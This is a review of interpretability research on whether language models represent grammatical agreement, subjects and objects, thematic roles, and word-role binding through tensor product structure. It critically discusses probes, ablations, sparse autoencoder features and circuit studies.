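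For each phenomenon, they kept the 1% of units (residual-stream coordinates) whose absolute activations at the last token differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. When they split the sentence pairs in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected for random sets.

To test whether the units matter, the researchers set them to zero and measured how often each model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. When the researchers used average values instead of zeros, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, which means much of this drop was not specific to the selected units.

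The sets for different kinds of agreement overlapped more than other sets did:

| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girls saw themselves") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

The three types involve different words and different relations. A noun agrees with its determiner inside the subject, while a verb agrees with the subject as a whole. The overlap could therefore come from units that compare the grammatical number of two words, whatever their syntactic relation. Such units would generalize beyond particular words, but they would not identify subjects.

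Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the set of units for one phenomenon and measured accuracy on that same phenomenon, so their ablations don't isolate the units that phenomena share. One could test for a common agreement mechanism by removing only the units shared by subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement, then checking whether accuracy falls more on both than on filler–gap sentences.

### A response to errors

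A more basic problem is that the selection method picks units that distinguish good sentences from bad ones after the model has read nearly all of the sentence, so it can pick units that register an unexpected word. Such a unit would respond to "The keys is lost" and to many other mistakes without helping to identify the subject.

A unit that responded to every kind of error would appear in all 67 sets, but the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, appeared in only 52. A unit could still respond to a broad class of surprises. To test this, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals made up 13% of the agreement sets.

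Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that the overlap between agreement and a change of word is smaller than the 15% to 23% overlap among types of agreement, and conclude that the units mainly capture syntax. But it is larger than the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. The comparison is rough because the materials differ, but a general response to unexpected words could account for much of the overlap.

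Filler–gap phenomena shared only 13% of their units with one another, but this may be compatible with the transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found. The units are single coordinates of the residual stream, and two constructions can share a direction even when other activity in the same coordinates hides it. The studies also measure different things. The direction in Pythia is active before the verb's object would appear and changes the model's predictions, while the coordinates' values differ after a mistake has appeared.

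### Agreement in 57 languages

Two languages usually share fewer words than two English constructions do, so units that work across languages are harder to explain by token identity. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units involved in subject–verb agreement across 57 languages in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs. In the full set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

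Languages with similar syntax are often related, and related languages also share words and endings. Serbo-Croatian and Czech share many of both. The correlation alone therefore doesn't distinguish shared grammar from shared tokens.

Russian and English are a better comparison because they use different alphabets. The units for agreement in Russian overlapped by about 10% with those for agreement in English, and by about 5% with those for other English phenomena. Both figures are well above 1%, and the difference between them suggests that something about agreement carries over between the two languages. For Chinese, the overlap with English agreement was only 2.2%.

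Within Chinese, the units for different types of agreement hardly overlapped either. The units for agreement between nouns and classifiers (the measure words that follow numerals) overlapped by 0.5% with those for other types of agreement, but by 2.1% with those for unrelated phenomena. Chinese has no subject–verb agreement, so this may reflect the language more than the model. But it weakens the claim that agreement forms a single category in all three languages.

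Interventions give more direct evidence. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers fifteen languages, four models, and three phenomena: subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, and filler–gap dependencies with objects. The researchers located a mechanism in one language and then measured its effect in others. They found that the models reuse mechanisms across languages for all three phenomena.

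### Features for number and tense in other languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for multilingual features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Aya was trained on 23 languages, while over 90% of Llama's training text was English. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. For each language and each grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, they also trained a linear probe on each sentence's summed activations.

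They then estimated which 32 features had the largest effect on each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. In Llama, removing every feature that was important in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

This shows what the probes depend on, which may differ from what the model uses. The autoencoders could also overstate how much the languages share. They were trained on mostly English text, so they had few examples for learning features that are active only in Turkish or Hebrew, even if the language models represent those languages separately.

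The researchers used translation to test whether Llama itself uses the shared features. They chose one of these features by hand for each grammatical property. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set the chosen feature at the last token to a multiple of its highest normal activation. They counted the change as successful if the probe assigned the translation a different value for that property, such as plural instead of singular. Changing one feature often succeeded and rarely affected other properties, but for some properties it often failed.

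Shared function words or output tokens cannot easily explain these results. The French verb "sont" and the German "sind" are different tokens, and Turkish can mark plural with an ending. A feature that makes the model choose the plural in each language must be connected to many different words.

This evidence is limited, partly because the researchers judged success with the same probes they had used to find the features. They also had to adjust the strength of the intervention for different languages and properties, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Number and tense are also not syntactic roles, so a multilingual plural feature leaves the same question open as the plural detectors in Pythia.

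### Minimal pairs for 145 properties

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, matched learned features to a much wider range of linguistic properties, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each one they wrote 50 sentences that have the property and made a minimal edit to remove it, for example by replacing "is eaten" with "eats" to remove the passive. They then scored each feature of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways:

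- Sufficiency: among pairs where the feature is off without the property, how often is it on with the property?
- Necessity: among pairs where the feature is on with the property, how often is it off without it?

For English syntax, the selected features averaged 79% and 87% at four layers, including an early one and a middle one. Minimal pairs hold the rest of the sentence constant, but they can't distinguish a response to a construction from a response to the function words that mark it. For example, a feature that responded only to "is" before a participle could score well on the passive, because the edit removes exactly those words.

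The effects on the output were modest. Amplifying a feature for linking verbs made them more prominent in 52% of generated texts, compared with 24% for random features. Removing it made them less prominent in 48%, compared with 40% for random features.

Jing and colleagues also compared 24 properties that exist in both English and Chinese. The two languages shared more features for meaning and language use than for word forms and syntax. This could be consistent with the transfer between languages in the intervention studies, because different features could have similar effects in the two languages. A shared feature could also have different effects in each.

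*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing whether intervening on a matched feature has the same effect in each language. It also suggests transliteration, which changes the script but not the grammar. If a plural feature found in English also works on Russian written in Latin letters, it should work on the same sentences in Cyrillic.

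## Do models represent who did what to whom, or only subject and object?

Passive sentences can distinguish a response to agents from a response to subjects. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" have the same agent but different subjects. Swapping the nouns in the active sentence, to get "The author saved the lawyer", changes both the agent and the subject.

Subject-verb agreement can't show whether a model represents who did what to whom or only subject and object. In English the verb agrees with its subject whether the subject acts or is acted on, so a model could make every verb agree correctly without representing who did what.

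### When the words suggest the wrong role

Before asking about agents, researchers had to show that models can tell subjects from objects even when the nouns suggest the wrong roles. In "The chef chopped the onion", the roles are easy to guess from the nouns alone. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) studied the cases where such a guess is wrong. They trained a small non-linear probe on each layer of BERT and GPT-2, using 864 subjects and 864 objects of transitive verbs. They also trained a probe on the word embeddings alone, and counted a noun as prototypical if this probe guessed its role correctly.

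The probes were accurate from the earliest layers for prototypical nouns. For other nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the incorrect role suggested by the embedding, and the probes became accurate only after the middle of the network. Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so an average over all nouns would have hidden this difference.

The researchers then swapped subjects and objects to get sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the same probes were accurate on both versions. Both contain the same words, so neither the noun itself nor the words around it can explain this result.

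It is harder to rule out that the probes relied on position. When Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, new probes did little better than chance on the non-prototypical nouns, so a noun's approximate position is not enough to identify its role. But scrambling can also move a noun past its verb, so the original probes could have relied on whether the noun comes before or after the verb. GPT-2 gave similar results, but it reads only from left to right. When it reaches "onion" in the swapped sentence, the main sign that the word is the subject is that no verb has appeared yet.

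The subjects of transitive verbs are also usually agents, so a probe for agents would have had nearly the same scores.

### Comparing whole sentences

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used passives to separate the two. They wrote 94 active sentences and four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the variants were:

| Variant | Agent and patient | Construction |
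|---|---|---|
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | same | active |
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | same | passive |
| "The author saved the lawyer" | reversed | active |
| "The attorney was rescued by the writer" | reversed | passive |

They compared each variant with the original in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In the last three models they used the activation at the full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. BERT reads in both directions, so they used a summary token that it adds at the start. They rescaled each coordinate of the activations to prevent a few extreme ones from dominating, and then calculated the cosine similarity:

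$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

If thematic roles influenced the activations most, the passive should be more similar to the original than the reversed sentence is. In all four models, the reversed sentence was more similar ($p < 10^{-9}$). The table gives a 95% confidence interval for how often this happened across the sets of sentences.

| Model | Reversed sentence more similar than the passive |
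|---|---|
| BERT | 95–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 88–98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77–91% |
| Persimmon 8B | 87–97% |

These figures are for the last layer, but the main finding held across layers.

People showed the opposite pattern. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, and analysed the ratings of 117. They rated the passive as much more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was. The reversed sentence scored about as low as the variant that changed the words, the construction and the roles.

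Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' activations more than thematic roles do, but the words alone could explain the ranking. The reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer", has the same tokens as the original, "The lawyer saved the author", while the passive adds "was" and "by". Even if the activations recorded only which words occur, and not their order, the reversed sentence would be more similar to the original than the passive would. Shared words clearly matter in these models, because "The attorney rescued the writer" was less similar to the original than either variant, despite having the same construction and roles.

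### Is overall similarity a fair test?

Cosine similarity depends on how large each component of an activation is, so it can miss a small component that the model uses. Suppose an activation has three components at right angles: one of length 5 for the words, one of length 3 for the construction, and one of length 1 for the thematic roles. Making the sentence passive reverses the sign of the second component, and reversing the roles reverses the sign of the third. Then

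$$\cos(\text{original}, \text{passive}) = \frac{25 - 9 + 1}{25 + 9 + 1} \approx 0.49$$

$$\cos(\text{original}, \text{reversed}) = \frac{25 + 9 - 1}{25 + 9 + 1} \approx 0.94$$

The similarities match the pattern in the experiment, even though the third component perfectly separates the two role assignments and a later layer could use it. The experiment therefore shows that thematic roles affect the activations only slightly, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the role information.

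The human ratings are also a different kind of measurement, because a participant can notice that a sentence is passive and still decide that this shouldn't affect the rating.

Denning and colleagues therefore looked for thematic roles in any subset of the coordinates. They wrote 50 sets of sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 constructions such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They count the woman in these examples as the patient, though linguists would usually call her the recipient. Each construction also appeared with the man and the woman reversed. With this much variety, a simple rule such as "the roles are reversed if the sentence contains *by*" no longer works.

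A linear classifier was trained to judge whether two sentences had the same role assignment, based on the difference between their activations. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance is 50%. Layer 5 of GPT-2 gave the best result, with an average between 59% and 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out, and was at or below chance in almost 35% of cases. This is weak evidence for a representation of thematic roles that works across constructions.

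A linear classifier could still miss roles that a model represents. The direction that distinguishes "the man gave the woman" from the reverse may depend on the nouns, and "doctor" and "nurse" may require a different direction. No single rule would then work for all the sets.

### What a more powerful decoder can recover

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer transformer to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. They applied this to seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", in which either person could plausibly help the other, the reconstruction was always correct, in every model and at all five layers tested. The activation at the full stop can therefore contain complete information about which noun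 is the subject and which is the object, even if overall similarity hardly reflects it.

These sentences were all active, so the subject was also the agent. McCoy and colleagues also tested more varied sentences, including passives, and the decoder usually reconstructed more than half of them word for word. They then approximated the activations by combining each word with a role. Roles based on the word's position in the sentence worked much better than roles based on its syntactic position, so the full stop seems to store mainly the words in order. Given all the words of "The author was saved by the lawyer", a decoder can identify the agent even if the language model has not.

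The age of the models is another reason not to generalise from the similarity results. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and Llama 2 and Persimmon from 2023. Denning and colleagues also excluded models trained on human feedback, because they wanted to know what word prediction alone can teach. McCoy and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, to turn active sentences into passives, and it got 94% right, though many of the sentences had relative clauses or other modifiers. However, a model could do this by moving the subject and object to new places, without representing which of them is the agent.

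### Attention heads that follow the agent

Denning and colleagues found better evidence in BERT's attention heads. They left out the other three models, whose heads can attend only to earlier words, because the method required attention in both directions. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they trained the same kind of classifier on ten attention weights between the content words of each sentence.

Several heads did well. The best, head 5 in layer 11, was 79% accurate on constructions absent from its classifier's training data. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the two sentences' syntax diverged, from 80% for the most similar constructions to 78% for the least similar. As a rough comparison, about 70% of the human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

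In this head, the verb and the direct object (such as "milk") both attend more to the agent than to the patient. The patient also attends more to the agent than the agent does to the patient. These patterns held in most of the constructions, whether the agent was the subject or came after "by". A head that attended to subjects would have attended more to the patient in many of the passives.

The head could still depend on the word "by", since every passive in the experiment used it to introduce the agent. Sentences such as "The woman was given the milk by the window" would test this. It is also unclear whether BERT uses the head to make predictions, because Denning and colleagues measured its attention but did not intervene on it.

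### Probing for answers to questions

Another approach is to test whether a model's activations help answer questions about an event. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used a dataset that pairs each sentence with questions about one of its verbs. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the questions include "Who took a walk?", and the answer is a phrase from the sentence.

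They trained four models, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then trained a linear probe to mark the start and end of each answer, either keeping the transformer's layers fixed (the frozen condition) or letting all the weights change (full fine-tuning). The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the probe found.

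| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 19M | 57M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers, trainable embeddings | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen layers, trainable embeddings | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Random layers, fixed embeddings | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Frozen layers, fixed embeddings | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

The frozen models scored 12 to 19 points higher than the random ones, which suggests that they had learned something about semantic roles from predicting text. Full fine-tuning added another 8 points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest, so much of what the task requires was either absent from the frozen layers or hard to extract with a linear probe.

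The bottom two rows suggest that the frozen layers contributed much less than 12 to 19 points. In the first three conditions, the token embeddings could change during training on the questions. As a stricter control, Griffiths and Musolesi froze every embedding except the one for the marker between question and sentence. The advantage over random layers shrank to about 3 to 4 points in the two larger models and was not significant in the smaller ones.

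The questions also contain cues that have little to do with thematic roles. "Where" calls for a place and "when" for a time, so a probe could often find the answer by looking for the right kind of phrase. For "who", the noun before the verb is usually the answer. Griffiths and Musolesi do not report separate results for passives, or for sentences in which two people could swap roles.

### Do larger models spread the roles out?

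Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons that respond to particular roles. They found the main patterns of variation in the MLP neurons, kept those that differed between roles, and selected the neurons that contributed most to them, up to 20 per layer. They then set the neurons for agents to zero in GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the change in F1 on questions whose answer is the agent.

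| Model | Without agent neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Removing the neurons clearly hurts performance in the smallest model of each family but has almost no effect in the largest. In the researchers' own 57M model, removing them raised the score for agents from 9.6 to 24.0, but this result comes from a single training run, and the starting score was very low. The researchers conclude that larger models represent roles in a more distributed way, partly through neurons that are redundant or interfere with each other.

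The selection method may explain some of the trend. Larger models have wider layers, so 20 neurons per layer are a smaller share of the total and may leave out more of the neurons that matter. Griffiths and Musolesi found mixed support in a second analysis, in which they removed whole attention layers and MLPs one at a time and counted how many made up 80% of the total effect on agents. The number rose from about 2 of 4 components in the smallest model to 21 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. But the share of components fell from 58% to 44%, so the effect became slightly more concentrated relative to the size of the model.

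It is also unclear whether these neurons respond to agents at all. In the 3.2M model, most of them are in the first two layers, where they could easily be responding to pronouns such as "he" or to words for people instead. To check, one could compare a neuron's activation at "lawyer" in "was saved by the lawyer" and "was saved near the lawyer".

### Circuits for destinations and instruments

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for circuits that handle other roles. Their minimal pairs differ only in a preposition:

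- "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a destination, such as "office".
- "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with an instrument, such as "truck".

The study covered eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, destination, source, path, location, time and topic. It did not include agent or patient, so it doesn't address who did what to whom. The models were three sizes of Pythia and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. For each role, the study kept several hundred or more sentence pairs in which the model predicted a suitable word for both sentences. It then used a form of attribution patching to estimate the importance of the links between attention heads and MLPs.

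In Pythia-1B, the 20 most important components accounted for 89% to 92% of each circuit's total importance. These shares are weaker evidence of localisation than they seem, because Aljaafari and colleagues calculated them after reducing each circuit to its 200 strongest links. The four circuits they describe in most detail contain only 31 to 36 components, so any 20 would account for 56% to 65% of the total even if all components were equally important.

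They also measured how much the circuits overlap between models by dividing the number of items the two lists share by the number of distinct items across both.

| Models | Shared components | Shared links |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 29% | 12% |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia-1B and Llama-1B | 51% | 14% |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. However, they identify components by type, layer and number, and heads are numbered arbitrarily, so head 2 of layer 12 in one model has no particular connection to the same-numbered head in another. MLPs are easier to match because there is one per layer, and they make up most of the components in the published diagrams. Pythia-1B and Llama-1B both have 16 layers. If their lists of 30 components shared only the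 16 MLPs, the overlap would already be 16 of 44 distinct components, or 36%.

The minimal pairs also leave a token-identity explanation open, because the model could have learned that places often follow "to the" and tools often follow "with the". To address this, Aljaafari and colleagues changed the prepositions for two roles, for example from "with the" to "using the". The circuits' faithfulness changed by only 0.02 for instruments and 0.05 for locations, so they don't depend on one preposition. But "using the" is also a strong cue for a tool. A harder test would keep the preposition and change the role, as in "ate the pasta with a fork" (instrument) and "ate the pasta with a friend" (companion).

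Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did keep the preposition the same in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using passive sentences. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a thing, such as "storm". They compared the average scores that GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B gave to several hundred nouns of each kind. The right kind of noun scored higher in both sentences for 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance.

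On pairs that the models got right, a circuit with 1.7% of Qwen's links reproduced at least 85% of the effect, while the other models needed 7% to 13% of their links. Punzo and colleagues found that MLPs mattered more than attention heads, and that the first layer's MLP was among the most important components in every model. This suggests that much of the effect starts with the identity of the verb, as expected for a selectional preference. The circuits might represent what kind of agent "inspected" takes, or only what tends to follow "inspected by the". In "The engineer inspected the bridge", the agent comes before the verb, so a circuit that represents the agent should also respond to "engineer" there.

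## Is a role stored separately from the word that fills it?

To represent who chased whom, a model has to connect each noun with a role. It could have one feature for "dog as subject", another for "dog as object", and so on for every noun. Or it could have separate vectors for "dog" and "subject" and a general way to combine them.

Whether a model stores roles separately from words matters when a word appears in a role for the first time. Suppose a model has seen "ocelot" only as an object. If each of its features combines a word with a role, it has had no examples from which to learn a feature for "ocelot as subject". A model with separate vectors for words and roles already has one for "ocelot" and one for subjects, and can combine them.

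Storing roles and words separately also requires fewer vectors. With 10,000 nouns and 20 roles, a model would need 10,020 separate vectors, compared with 200,000 features if each one combined a noun with a role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that natural language would require far too many combined features. Researchers have trained dictionaries with tens of millions of features, so the number alone doesn't rule out combined features. The bigger problem is that the model would have to learn each combination from its own examples.

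Adding role vectors to word vectors can lose track of which word has which role. In the residual stream at "dog", a model can add a vector for "subject" to the vector for "dog" without ambiguity, because there is only one noun. But the stream at the full stop may have to represent the whole sentence. If it contained the sum of "dog", "cat", "subject" and "object", it would be the same for "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog".

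### Multiplying words by roles

The tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, solves this problem by multiplication. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, and its role has a vector $r_i$. Their tensor product is a table of numbers in which the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of $f_i$ times the $b$-th number of $r_i$. The representation of the sentence is the sum of these tables:

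$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Let "dog" be $(2, 1)$, "cat" $(-1, 2)$, "subject" $(1, 0)$ and "object" $(1, 1)$. We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Then "dog chases cat" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and "cat chases dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

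The left column is the same in both, because it is just the sum of the two word vectors. The right column contains the object. To recover the subject, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with "subject" and 0 with "object". That vector is $u = (1, -1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \text{dog}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \text{cat}$$

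This step, called unbinding, also works for words that have never been subjects. If "fox" is $(3, 1)$, the table for "fox chases cat" has the rows $(2, -1)$ and $(3, 2)$, and multiplying it by the same $u$ gives $(3, 1)$. Recovery is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so two-dimensional role vectors allow only two roles.

### Fitting the structure to a model's activations

A transformer's activation is a vector, not a table, and nobody designed it as a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether activations can be approximated by writing the table as one long vector and applying a linear map:

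$$\hat{h} = W \operatorname{vec}(T) + b$$

Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each word in a sentence a role.
2. Training adjusts the word vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the real activation $h$.
3. The researchers replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$ and check whether the network that reads it still gives the right output.

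For activations at the full stop, the network in the last step is the decoder from the previous section, which reconstructs the sentence. The main role schemes differ in what they record about a word such as "spy":

| Role scheme | "The spy helped the poet" | "The tall spy helped the poet" |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | present | present |
| Position | second from left, fourth from right | third from left, fourth from right |
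| Syntax | subject of the main verb | subject of the main verb |

For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", roles for subject, verb and object gave a perfect score in all seven language models. On more varied sentences, roles based on position worked better than roles based on syntax. This might have been because the decoder's task was to produce the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce the sentence's grammatical analysis instead. Position still worked best.

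The decoders often did better with the approximation than with the real activation. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the real activations and 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the structure imperfectly and that the approximation removes the noise. But DISCOVER computes the approximation from the sentence's words, so the approximation can also restore information that the activation had lost. A high score with the approximation shows that the chosen structure contains what the decoder needs, but the activation may contain less.

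If the parts really are separate, one should be able to replace a single word. To change "spy" to "judge" in the subject role, McCoy and colleagues subtracted one product and added another:

$$h' = h - W \operatorname{vec}(f_{\text{spy}} \otimes r_{\text{subj}}) + W \operatorname{vec}(f_{\text{judge}} \otimes r_{\text{subj}})$$

They made 1,000 such edits for each model, each replacing one subject or object in a two-clause sentence. The decoder produced the intended sentence almost as often as it reconstructed unedited ones, so the edit changes one noun and preserves the others. Because the decoder is a separate network, this doesn't show that the language model uses this information.

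### Testing new combinations of word and role

Neither a good fit nor a successful edit proves that a network stores words and roles separately. If the word and role vectors have enough dimensions, DISCOVER can in effect learn an unrelated code for every word-role pair. McCoy and colleagues showed this with a small network that gave each letter-position pair its own random vector. DISCOVER approximated the network well, although it had no separate vectors for letters or positions.

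The decisive test applies the approximation to word-role pairs that were absent from DISCOVER's training data. For example, "doctor" might appear as an object but never as a subject. DISCOVER can predict the activation for "doctor" as a subject only if that activation resembles a combination of the activations for "doctor" in other roles and for other words as subjects. On the network with random vectors, DISCOVER failed this test completely.

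Guessing can score well when a sentence has few unfamiliar pairs. With only one, the remaining word must go in the remaining place, so guessing is always right. With $n$ unfamiliar pairs there are $n!$ arrangements, so the chance of guessing correctly is $1/n!$. The two-clause sentences have four nouns, so if all four pairs are unfamiliar, the chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

DISCOVER did substantially better than this in all seven models, except at the first layer of some. It needed an added penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. On validation examples with five unfamiliar pairs, accuracy in three models was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty pushes DISCOVER toward a shared structure, but it could not produce correct predictions if the activations had no such structure.

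This is good evidence against completely unrelated codes for each pair. But the language model had probably seen "doctor" as a subject many times, even though DISCOVER had not, so the result doesn't show that the model could place a new word in a known role. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for combinations it has encountered.

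### Building autoencoder features from words and roles

Zhang and McCoy tried to explain several existing methods, including sparse autoencoders, with the same structure. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 nouns and five verbs. They fitted tensor products to the activations of three language models at the full stop, and to the outputs of three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. These explained 64% to 74% of the variance in the language models and 90% to 94% in the embedding models.

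They then derived a feature for each pair of word and role. For "actor" as a subject, the calculation unbinds the subject and compares the result with "actor":

$$s = f_{\text{actor}}^{\top}\, T\, u_{\text{subj}}$$

In the small example above, the corresponding feature for "dog" as a subject is 5 for "dog chases cat" and 0 for "cat chases dog". Since one can approximately recover $T$ from $h$ with a linear map $W^+$, the same score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant:

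$$w = (W^+)^{\top}(u_{\text{subj}} \otimes f_{\text{actor}}), \qquad s = w \cdot h - w \cdot b$$

This has the same form as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder before ReLU, so the researchers could build an autoencoder without training it. It had 159 features, one for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. They compared it with one trained in the usual way. The reconstruction score, $R^2$, is the share of variance that the autoencoder reproduces. Feature quality is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence that has its word in the right role than on one that doesn't, counting ties as half.

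| Model | $R^2$, built | Quality, built | $R^2$, trained | Quality, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.93 | 99.8% | 0.98 | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.97 | 100.0% | 0.99 | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.92 | 99.5% | 0.98 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 99.3% | 0.98 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.98 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 97.9% |

The scores are high, but they are weak evidence that the features distinguish roles. A feature that responded to "actor" as either subject or object would be active on every sentence with "actor" as the subject. Among sentences with a different subject, it would be active only on the one in 77 with "actor" as the object. Counting each tie as half, its quality would be about 99.4%, so a feature that ignores roles could match or beat some of the built ones.

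High reconstruction scores are also easier to achieve with an autoencoder. It receives the activation it has to rebuild and can give each feature any positive value, whereas the tensor product has to predict the activation from three words. For the language models, the 64% to 74% is therefore a better measure of how well the structure fits than the 0.98 or 0.99 in the table.

Linear probes give better evidence. Zhang and McCoy built one probe to identify the subject and another to identify the object. The two probes used the same word vectors and differed only in the unbinding vector. On Qwen3-8B, their accuracy was 99.7% and 98.3%, respectively. A probe that detected both nouns but not their roles would be right about half the time.

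A dictionary of learned features may contain "actor as subject" even though the language model stores "actor" and "subject" separately. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely because it favours combined features. The dictionary may also lack a general feature for subjects. In the small example, the vector for "dog" as a subject is $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ and the vector for "cat" as a subject is $(-1, 0, 2, 0)$. These vectors are at right angles, so a feature that points along one does not respond to the other, even though the same unbinding vector recovers the word from both.

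*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a similar case outside language, in a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's activations. The researchers recovered these probes from a smaller set of shared parts: vectors for the squares, vectors for the colours and a matrix that binds them. Linear directions that look like independent features can therefore have a common structure.

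### Is the stored role only a position?

In sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so DISCOVER would give the same result whether the role is labelled "subject" or "second word". The same problem affects all of Zhang and McCoy's sentences and the two-clause sentences used for the edits.

It also affects the tests with unfamiliar pairs, where McCoy and colleagues deliberately used fixed templates. If they had withheld "doctor" as a subject but let it appear in the same position in another role, DISCOVER could have learned about the withheld pair from that position. The tests are therefore evidence that a word is stored separately from its place in the sentence, but they can't show whether that place is defined by syntactic role or by position.

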